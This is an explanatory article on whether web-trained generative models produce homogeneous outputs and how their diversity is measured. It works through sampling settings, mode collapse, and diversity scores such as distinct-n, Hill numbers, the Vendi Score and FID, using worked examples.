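# Do Generative Models Trained on Web Data Produce Homogeneous Outputs, and How Is Their Diversity Measured?

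## What does it mean for a model's outputs to be diverse?

A generative model is a program that learns from a large set of examples and then produces new items of the same kind, such as sentences, computer code or pictures. Today's chat assistants and image generators learned mostly from material on the web. Most of their outputs are partly random, so the same request sent twice usually produces two different outputs. The diversity of a model's outputs is how much a set of such outputs differ from one another, and a set whose members differ little is homogeneous.

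Diversity is a property of a whole set of answers, so someone who reads only one answer can't tell whether it is lacking. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the much-discussed request "Write a metaphor about time" as their lead example. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models, and the dominant group of answers compared time to a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers, though they dispute how the earlier paper described the rest. Each of these river metaphors may be beautifully written, and the repetition is perhaps not a problem for someone who asks only once.

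### A distribution over answers

For a given prompt, a model gives some probability to every output it could produce. Together these probabilities are its output distribution, and each answer is one draw from it. A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it, is the product of these steps:

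$$P(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. For the time metaphor, a single factor can matter a great deal, because the word after "Time is a" determines whether the answer will be about a river or a thief. The later words can still vary a lot, so fifty answers may share one idea even if they differ in nearly every sentence.

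Image generators also have an output distribution, even when they never calculate a probability. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a generator that turns random numbers into a picture, and the pictures it produces from many random inputs follow a distribution. In both text and images, a mode is an output, or a cluster of similar outputs, to which the distribution assigns high probability. For example, answers that compare time to a river are a mode of most assistants' answers about time.

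Two settings change the odds at the moment of drawing. Temperature, $t$, divides the model's raw score $u$ for each token before the scores become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(u_k/t)}{\sum_{j} \exp(u_j/t)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution alone, a lower one sharpens it and a higher one flattens it. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the others and rescales what remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three words could follow "Time is a":

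| Next word | Model's own probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 80% | 96.2% | 59.4% | 84.2% |
| thief | 15% | 3.4% | 25.7% | 15.8% |
| weaver | 5% | 0.4% | 14.9% | 0% |

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens are together drawn often enough to disrupt a text. They found that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, produced incoherent text when they sampled without a cut-off and repetitive text when they searched for the most probable output instead. They also cite earlier findings that a lower temperature improves quality but reduces diversity.

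People who study a model often see only a sample of its possible outputs. A metaphor with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 answers, so a small sample can make a model look less diverse than it is.

### How training shapes the distribution

Few developers describe their training in full. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for the institute's Olmo 3 language models.

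The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token throughout a mix of about six trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, make up 76.1% of that mix. A model does best at this task when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If seven in ten comparable passages liken time to a river, the ideal pretrained model assigns that comparison a probability of 70%.

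A base model has gone through pretraining but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It reflects the web only roughly. Olmo 3, for example, went through an additional, shorter training phase of 100 billion tokens before its release as a base model. More than half of these tokens came from sources that the team labels synthetic, including sample instructions and worked reasoning.

Everything after that is post-training, which comes in three main kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction, now on good responses to given prompts. Preference optimisation uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these judgements, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model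 and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises it, trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

The newest kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. It replaces the learned judge with a program that checks the answer. Such a program can check a sum, or whether a reply followed a formatting instruction, but not whether a metaphor is good. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

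Pretraining and SFT reward a model for imitating a varied set of examples, whereas preference optimisation and RLVR reward it for responses that score well. With these later methods, repeating one good river metaphor fifty times earns the same score as writing fifty different metaphors of the same quality.

### Four things that people confuse

Complaints that AI writing "all sounds the same" can refer to different kinds of similarity. Within-model similarity is how alike one model's answers are when it gets the same request many times. Between-model similarity is how alike different models' answers to the same request are. If one assistant always writes about a river and another always writes about a thief, each repeats itself, but a person who consults both gets two ideas. Conversely, two assistants that both draw evenly on the same twenty metaphors are interchangeable, although any two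 of their answers will usually differ. A score that only averages over pairs of answers could easily miss that the assistants are interchangeable.

Novelty is how far a single answer departs from what people have already written, whereas diversity is how much a model's answers differ from one another. An assistant that gave everyone the same startling comparison would be novel but homogeneous, while one that rotated through twenty proverbs would be varied but unoriginal.

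Diversity is also separate from accuracy. When a question has one right answer, spread in the model's output distribution mostly means error. If a model assigns 80% probability to "yes" and 20% to "no", it should answer "probably yes" every time rather than give a fifth of its users the answer "no".

### When variety is wanted

Whether homogeneous outputs are a problem depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term functional diversity for differences that a user would find meaningful, and sorts requests into eight types by what should vary. The answer to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should stay the same, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. If a model is asked repeatedly to simulate rolling a die, all six numbers should appear. Solutions to a mathematics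 problem may use different methods but should reach the same result.

People most obviously want variety in stories, where the plot, setting or genre has to differ and rewording the same idea adds little. Requests for advice or opinions call for different points of view, and sameness probably matters most on contested questions, since one assistant may be answering them for millions of people. Different perspectives also help with questions about history, but Jain and colleagues warn that a model pushed to vary its answers in the wrong way could misstate what happened.

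This makes diversity partly a matter of human judgement, so it matters whether people agree. Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge 105 pairs of responses as "same" or "different". Half of the participants used a general definition and half used the definition for that type of request. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90, which suggests that people recognise a meaningful difference. The study was small, though, with five prompts per type, and agreement was lowest, at 74%, on creative writing, which is the subject of much of the argument about homogeneity.

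### Compared with what?

Nobody can read and sort hundreds of thousands of answers by hand, so researchers usually turn each one into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, computed by a separate model, that represents a text or image in such a way that similar items get similar lists. The usual score for a pair of embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

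$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A similarity score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. Jiang and colleagues report that answers from one model to one prompt typically average above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. A score of 0.8 is therefore far above the median for unrelated prompts but only modestly above the median for different ideas on the same prompt.

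A number like 0.8 therefore says little until somebody names a baseline, the set of outputs against which to judge the model. There are at least five candidates, and they answer different questions:

- The training data. This baseline shows whether the model has lost variety that was there to learn. It is hard to apply to one prompt, because the web holds few direct replies to "Write a metaphor about time".
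- Human answers to the same prompt. These fit the worry that AI text will displace human writing. But the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, so a crowd of people might produce it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers and set it aside, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. There is also a choice between fifty people who answer once and one person who answers fifty times.
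- A web search. For many users this is the realistic alternative to asking an assistant, and a page of results usually comes from several authors.
- Another model. Comparing an assistant with its own base model isolates what post-training did.
- An even spread over all valid answers. This is right for a die. For metaphors nobody can list the valid answers, and it is not obvious that a strained comparison should come up as often as a good one.

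Whether a model's outputs count as diverse can depend on the baseline. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60% of its outputs, web passages about time do so equally often, and people given the same prompt do so 40% of the time. The model then matches the web data, but its outputs are less varied than people's and far from an even spread. "AI is homogeneous" and "AI just reflects its data" would both be fair descriptions.

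### Mode collapse, model collapse and the early history

Mode collapse means that a model produces only a few of the modes it should cover, and which modes it should cover again depends on the baseline. It can happen in a single training run on purely human data. Model collapse is a different process, in which successive models lose rare content because they train on the outputs of earlier models. A web full of AI text might create these conditions.

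The older of the two problems first became well known in image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the design from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, a generator makes images while a second network tries to tell them from real ones. In theory the generator ends up matching the data exactly, but Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a "Helvetica scenario" in which it turns many different random inputs into the same output. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that complete collapse was rare in practice but partial collapse was common, such as several pictures of the same dog from different angles. Text models had a similar problem. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, showed that neural dialogue systems tended to reply "I don't know" to almost anything, including "what is your name?".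 Only 0.45% of the sentences in their film-subtitle data contained the phrase, but the system picked the single most likely reply. "I don't know" fits every question, while the probability of a real answer is split between Robert, John and every other name. The term "mode collapse" reached chat-style models with Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that follows instructions. At temperature 1 it gave nearly the same reply to "are bugs real?" every time, often with more than 99% of the probability on one next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it favoured 97, while its base model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse to RLHF, but a correction reported that text-davinci-002 had probably never been trained with RLHF. A follow-up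 post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in this supervised fine-tuned model than in OpenAI's RLHF model.

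## How is the variety of a set of outputs scored?

A few answers from text-davinci-002 to the question of whether bugs are real are enough for a reader to notice the repetition, but comparing dozens of models on hundreds of prompts requires a numerical score. Many such scores exist. The simplest kind is reference-free, meaning that it is calculated from the outputs alone, without real data for comparison.

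Reference-free scores differ mainly in what counts as a difference between outputs. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separate content, the message of a text, from form, how that message is expressed. They had crowdworkers write sets of five replies to lines such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set included "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Another included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but every reply in the second set has the same message.

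### Wording

Most scores for wording use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The best known is distinct-n, which goes back to the paper by Li and colleagues about dialogue systems that kept replying "I don't know":

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

"Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain eight words in total, five of them distinct, so their distinct-1 score is 0.625. They contain six two-word sequences, four of them distinct, so their distinct-2 score is 0.67.

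The trouble is length. A long text has to reuse words like "the", so distinct-n falls as answers get longer, even if the writing is no more repetitive. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found a roughly linear decline with length in several collections of conversations, Reddit and Twitter among them. It proposed expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), which divides by the number of different n-grams to expect from chance alone. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, write it as follows, for $U$ different n-grams out of $T$ in total and a vocabulary of size $V$:

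$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

The denominator is the average number of different items that $T$ random draws from $V$ equally likely items would produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a thousand draws give about 990 different items, but 100,000 draws give only about 43,200. For a long text, EAD therefore divides by a much smaller number than distinct-n does. Real words are far from equally likely, so the correction is approximate. EAD can exceed 1, and Karouzos and colleagues cap it at 1.

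Self-BLEU looks at overlap between outputs. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many n-grams a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the set as the references and averages the result, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines it:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\, S \setminus \{s\})$$

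For this measure, a high value means the outputs are alike. The computation required grows with the square of the number of outputs, so the measure can't be used for very large sets.

Compression is an alternative that takes little computation. Programs such as gzip shrink a file by replacing repeated strings with short pointers, so a repetitive set of answers shrinks more than a varied one. The compression ratio compares the file sizes before and after. Papers differ on which size they divide by the other, so a low ratio can mean either high or low variety. *SPA* (2026) uses the ratio to compare ways of rewriting articles as training text, and its low ratios mean repetitive text. *SPA* also compresses the sequence of parts of speech, which picks up repeated sentence patterns such as the one shared by "Time is a river" and "Hope is a candle".

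*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that compression ratios, which are fast to compute, capture much the same information as slower overlap scores. It recommends reporting the compression ratio together with self-BLEU and the repetition of long n-grams, because the three correlate only weakly. All of these scores still depend on text length. The usual fix is a crude one, which is to cut texts to the same length. The *SPA* team, for example, dropped every text under 100 words and cut the rest to exactly 100.

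Paraphrasing can raise all of these scores without adding any new meaning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled stories from the Olmo 3 base model and from its reasoning version. EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the reasoning version, while a score based on meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at wording would conclude that post-training had more than tripled the variety of the stories.

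### Meaning, pair by pair

That second score was the mean pairwise cosine distance. For $K$ outputs with embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_K$, it is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Tevet and Berant point out that the same recipe turns any similarity score for two sentences into a diversity score for a set.

Ecologists use nearly the same quantity under the name of Rao's quadratic entropy, $Q$. It is the average difference between two members drawn at random, where the same member may come up twice. Those self-comparisons make it slightly smaller than $D$, by a factor of $(K-1)/K$. If all embeddings have length 1, it also has a very simple form:

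$$Q = 1 - \lVert \bar{e} \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the embeddings. If they all point the same way, the average has length 1 and $Q$ is zero. If they point in many directions they cancel out, and $Q$ approaches 1.

An average over pairs has two weaknesses. First, it saturates as the number of ideas grows. If a set consists of $m$ equally common ideas that have nothing in common, $Q$ equals $1 - 1/m$, so going from two ideas to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from twenty to forty only raises it from 0.95 to 0.975. Second, it can hide duplicates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. One program's sample contained clusters of exact copies, but the program still ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity because a typical pair was very different.

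Cosine similarity is also only a rough guide to whether two answers express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model sort answers to 15 prompts by core idea. A pair with the same idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Entailment-based scores ask a more pointed question about each pair. They use a classifier that estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average the result over both directions to get $s_{ij}$, and compute

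$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

A value near 0 means that the answers imply one another, a value near 1 that they are logically unrelated, and a value above 1 that contradictions outweigh agreement. The score is useful on contested questions, where opposing answers such as "the law works" and "the law does not work" share most of their words. It can be hard to interpret, though. Karouzos and colleagues found net contradictions in Olmo 3's answers on contested topics and couldn't determine whether the answers reflected several viewpoints or were just incoherent. The classifiers were also trained on single sentences, so for longer texts the team compared first sentence with first sentence, second with second and so on, which seems crude for two stories that develop differently.

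### Ideas and effective numbers

Another approach is to sort the answers into classes, one per idea, and then describe how the answers spread over the classes. Ecologists do this with species. For a class with share $p_i$ of the answers, the Hill number of order $q$ is

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ sets how much rare classes matter. Order 0 counts the classes. Order 1, defined as the limit as $q$ approaches 1, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. Order 2 is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which depends mostly on the common classes.

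Suppose 80% of a model's metaphors compare time to a river, 10% to a thief, 5% to a weaver and 5% to a fire.

- Order 0 gives 4, because there are four ideas.
- For order 1, the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.150 + 0.150 ≈ 0.708, and $e^{0.708}$ is about 2.03.
- For order 2, the squared shares add up to 0.655, and 1/0.655 is about 1.53.

If each idea had a share of 25%, every order would give 4. Hill numbers are therefore effective numbers of ideas. By order 1, the lopsided set is about as varied as a set with two equally common ideas. A model with a score of 8 is twice as diverse as one with a score of 4, whereas doubling the entropy or the average distance doesn't mean doubling the diversity. Rao's $Q$ is closely related to order 2. If different ideas count as completely different, $Q$ is 0.345 in this example, and $1/(1-Q)$ is 1.53, the same as the order 2 score.

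No single order is correct, and an effective number alone can mislead. A score of 2 may come from two equally common ideas, or from one dominant idea and a few rarer ones, as in this example. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the share of the most common idea.

The result also depends on the rule for sorting outputs into groups. In their 750 metaphors about time, the effective number of comparisons (order 1) was 6.23, but 132 of the answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. Merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would change the number again, and the data don't determine whether to merge them.

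People can sort a few hundred answers, but larger sets need a program. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used a language model to break answers into 70 million individual claims. A claim joined an existing class if it and at least one member implied each other. Because a chain of such matches can put claims with different meanings in the same class, a second step broke up the larger classes. In an automated check calibrated against human annotators, the classes averaged 4.17 out of 5 for quality, with a miss rate of about 14%.

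### Why equal samples can be unfair

Collecting the same number of answers from every model can understate how much the models differ in variety. A repetitive model may stop producing new answers after the first 100, while a varied one would keep producing them for much longer.

Wright and colleagues deal with this by estimating coverage, the share of a model's output distribution that belongs to classes already in the sample. They use an estimator from ecology:

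$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,f_1^{2}}{n\,\bigl(2f_2 + (n-1)\,f_1\bigr)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, $f_1$ the number of classes that appear exactly once, and $f_2$ the number that appear exactly twice. If many classes have appeared only once, the next draw will probably bring a new class.

Suppose two models each produce 100 claims (the numbers are invented). The first model's sample has 10 classes that appear once and 5 that appear twice, which gives a coverage of about 90%. The second's has 40 that appear once and 10 that appear twice, for a coverage of about 60%, so it misses much more of its model's distribution. Rarefaction discards claims from the first sample at random until its coverage also falls to 60%. The Hill numbers of the two samples then describe the same proportion of each distribution.

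Cutting samples to matching coverage throws away data, and at low coverage the comparison leaves out most of the rare ideas. The method can also fail if one source is far more varied than the rest. In the Wright study, coverage of the web pages was so low that the team didn't cut the models' samples to match, and they treat the web search score as a lower bound.

### The Vendi Score and effective rank

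Sorting requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers share an idea. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, allows for partial similarity. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ outputs, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The Vendi Score is the order-1 Hill number of these shares:

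$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

For two outputs with a similarity of 0.7, the matrix is

$$\frac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.35 \\ 0.35 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, their entropy is about 0.423, and the score is $e^{0.423} \approx 1.53$. Two identical outputs would score 1, and two completely dissimilar outputs would score 2.

Different ideas on one prompt typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so a river metaphor and a thief metaphor may count as only one and a half items. The undercount is greater in larger sets. Ten different ideas with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair have a Vendi Score of about 3.2. It's therefore risky to read a Vendi Score based on raw cosines as a number of ideas, although comparing scores from the same set-up can still be informative.

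The Vendi Score does respond to duplicates. The molecule generator that looked so diverse by average dissimilarity came last by this measure. Friedman and Dieng also tested two GANs on composite images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. Both GANs produced all 1,000, so a count of modes would show nothing missing, but their Vendi Scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the original images. In a test on photo captions, with similarity based on shared n-grams, five captions by different people averaged 4.88 out of a possible 5, while five captions from a search for the most probable text scored only about three.

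*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to other orders, as with Hill numbers. It recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, since low orders respond to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

Effective rank applies the same entropy formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, after converting them to shares. Schaeffer and colleagues subtract the average embedding before computing it. It then measures how many directions the answers spread in, regardless of how far they spread, so near-identical answers can score high. Among their twelve topics for metaphors, "time" was the least diverse by average distance between answers from the same model but the second most diverse by effective rank. The answers clustered around the river metaphor, but their small differences pointed in many directions.

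Any score based on embeddings depends on which embedding is used. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, computed Vendi Scores for nine sets of handwritten digits. A set of thickened digits had the lowest score when they used raw pixels, but the highest when they used features that record the directions of edges. The different versions of the score agreed better on chest X-rays, so the choice doesn't always matter this much. For text, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second embedding model and reached the same conclusions, but the average similarity between outputs from the same model rose from 0.805 to 0.831, so a cut-off like 0.8 doesn't carry over from one embedding model to another.

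### Within models, between models and in the pool

Many studies pool the answers of several models, and a single score for the pool mixes the variety within each model's answers with the variety between models. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two forests that have the same 50 species of tree. Every plot in the first forest contains all 50 species, while each plot in the second contains only one, which differs from plot to plot. The forests as a whole look equally diverse, but individual plots are much more diverse in the first.

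Ecologists separate alpha diversity (within a plot), beta diversity (between plots) and gamma diversity (the whole forest). With models in place of plots, alpha corresponds to within-model similarity and beta to between-model similarity, except that a high diversity means a low similarity. For Rao's $Q$, the parts add up exactly if every model contributes the same number of answers:

$$Q_{\text{pool}} = Q_{\text{within}} + Q_{\text{between}}$$

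$Q_{\text{within}}$ is the average of the models' own scores, and $Q_{\text{between}}$ measures how far apart the models' average embeddings are. In the earlier example, one assistant always writes about a river and the other always writes about a thief. If the two ideas count as completely different, $Q_{\text{within}}$ is 0, and the pool's score of 0.5 comes entirely from the difference between the assistants. If both assistants instead draw evenly on the same twenty metaphors, $Q_{\text{within}}$ and the pool's score are both 0.95, so $Q_{\text{between}}$ is 0.

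Real models fall in between. For Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors, $Q$ averaged 0.191 within models and 0.341 in the pool over the twelve topics, and the difference of 0.150 is the variety between models. Effective rank does not add up this way. It averaged 17.4 within a model and 6.5 between the models' averages, but 43.7 in the pool, because different models varied in partly different directions.

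### Do the scores match human judgement?

Tevet and Berant tested the scores in two ways. First they generated sets of ten replies at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and checked how closely each score followed the temperature. Then they turned to content. Crowdworkers wrote five replies that differed as much as possible, picked one of them and rephrased it five times. A score for content should separate the first kind of set from the second. The table gives rank correlations for one of their three tasks, completing a sentence from its first three words, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

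| Score | Follows temperature | Follows content |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Cosine distance (Sentence-BERT embeddings) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Human rating of the whole set | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n scores tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, but they were poor at measuring diversity of content. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the form of outputs. That is plausible for the small models they used, such as GPT-2, but it may not hold for current ones.

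They also assembled about 3,000 sets in which distinct-n had no correlation with variety in content. Every embedding-based score did worse on these sets, so part of its apparent ability to measure variety in content had come from differences in wording. For replies to Reddit comments, the correlation with variety in content was 0.6 for the best automatic score and 0.7 for human ratings.

Human ratings also have problems. People rated a varied set as less diverse if the writing was bad, so Tevet and Berant asked about quality first and then told raters to ignore quality when judging diversity. Raters also struggled to judge more than ten replies at once. Studies now often collect 50 answers per prompt, many of them several paragraphs long, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody has repeated this kind of validation at that scale.

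### Predictability as a measure

Nearly all the scores described so far can rate nonsense as diverse. Random characters share few n-grams and hardly compress. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can also get a high Vendi Score, and they advise reporting a separate measure of quality.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) builds a quality check into its diversity score, Decan. The score relies on a base model's ability to pick up patterns in its input. After processing nine river metaphors, a base model can predict a tenth more easily than a first thief metaphor.

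The calculation runs as follows. A base model $\theta$ processes the prompt $p$ and then the answers $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ one after another. For each answer, its surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it had, given the prompt and the earlier answers, divided by its length in bytes (a byte is about one letter of English):

$$a_k = \frac{-\log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1, \ldots, r_{k-1}, p)}{\text{bytes in } r_k}$$

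Khoriaty and colleagues average this over many random orderings of the answers and keep the last value, $a_n$, which is the surprise that remains after all the other answers. A second calculation gives the surprise $h_i$ of each answer on its own, with only the prompt before it. From this comes a coherence term, $C$, which is low for text that the base model finds implausible. The score is the product:

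$$C = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i}, \qquad \text{Decan} = C \times a_n$$

An invented example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose ordinary answers have a surprise of 1 bit per byte on their own, so $C$ is 0.5. If the surprise only drops to 0.8 after the other answers, the set is varied and scores 0.4. If it drops to 0.1, the answers are repetitive and score 0.05. Random characters might stay at 6 bits per byte even after the other answers, but $C$ is then 1/64, so they score only about 0.09.

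Tests on artificial sets mostly bore this out, with one awkward exception:

| Artificial set | Scored with GPT-2 | Scored with Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| One idea repeated | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Several ideas, scrambled text | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Several ideas, coherent text | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With Qwen2.5-3B, the more capable of the two base models, scrambled text scored higher than coherent text. The ten coherent answers contained only three ideas, which a good predictor soon learns to expect. The score therefore depends on the base model that computes it, and Khoriaty and colleagues suggest looking at the whole curve of $a_k$ in such cases.

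On Tevet and Berant's sentence completions, the best possible cut-off on Decan separated varied sets from rephrased ones with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT. Decan trailed on all nine content tests. These results may overstate Decan's accuracy, because the team chose the formula after seeing results on this benchmark. A later test on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, is better evidence because the formula was already fixed. Decan fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.281 for the finished assistant, and EAD and Sentence-BERT also showed a loss of variety.

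Answer length distorts this score too. Later bytes in an answer are easier to predict than earlier ones, so longer answers look less surprising. Khoriaty and colleagues cut all answers to a prompt to the same length and dropped the 111 of 300 prompts that had too little text left.

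## How are outputs compared with real data?

A model's Vendi Score alone doesn't show whether its outputs leave anything out. A generator of animal pictures could score well by producing many different cats and no dogs. To detect such gaps, researchers compare the outputs with a reference set, usually real examples of the kind the model learned from. Most measures for this come from image generation, where large reference sets are easy to obtain.

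### The Inception Score and the Fréchet distance

The Inception Score, which dates from 2016, still does without a reference set. It uses Inception, a program that sorts photos into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each generated image $x$, Inception gives a probability $p(y|x)$ to each class $y$. Averaging these over all the images gives $p(y)$, and the score is

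$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The score is high if Inception gives one class a high probability for each image and the images belong to many classes. If that probability is 1 for every image, the score is the effective number of classes (order 1), so ten equally common classes give a score of 10.

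A generator that had memorised one perfect picture per class would get the maximum Inception Score. The score can also rise when a generator produces images outside the target, because it uses no reference set. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) took five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, as the target. They then scored sets containing one class, two classes and so on up to ten. The Inception Score generally kept rising after the fifth class, although the added classes were not in the target.

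The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from 2017, does use real images, and it has become the standard score for image generators. Inception turns each real and each generated image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The calculation treats each set of embeddings as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures the distance between the real cloud $r$ and the generated cloud $g$:

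$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two clouds have the same mean and covariance.

In one dimension, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A model with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has lost half the spread. A model with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 has too much spread. A third model has the right spread but a mean of 1. All three have an FID of 1, so the score alone can't distinguish these errors.

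Real generators can also have similar FIDs but fail in different ways. Sajjadi and colleagues compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with an FID of 49. One drew clear digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew all ten badly. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) reports nearly equal FIDs for two versions of StyleGAN, a generator of faces. One version produced good faces with limited variety, and practically every image from the other was visibly broken. A generator can also miss much of the variety in the real images and still have a good FID, because those images varied little to begin with. This happened when BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet pictures, produced images of lemons and broccoli.

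Even so, a reference set adds information. Sourget and colleagues trained classifiers on five different selections of chest X-rays and found that FID, which uses a reference set, tracked the classifiers' performance better than the Vendi Score or the Inception Score, which do not. However, five selections are very few to compare.

### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed replacing the single number with two. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are realistic, and recall is the share of the real variety that the model can produce. Formally, let $P$ be the real distribution and $Q$ the model's. The model has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if both distributions can be split up around a common part $\mu$:

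$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here $\nu_P$ is what the model misses and $\nu_Q$ is what it adds.

Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, and a model draws only realistic cats. The overlap is cats, which make up all of the model's images and half of the real ones, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5.

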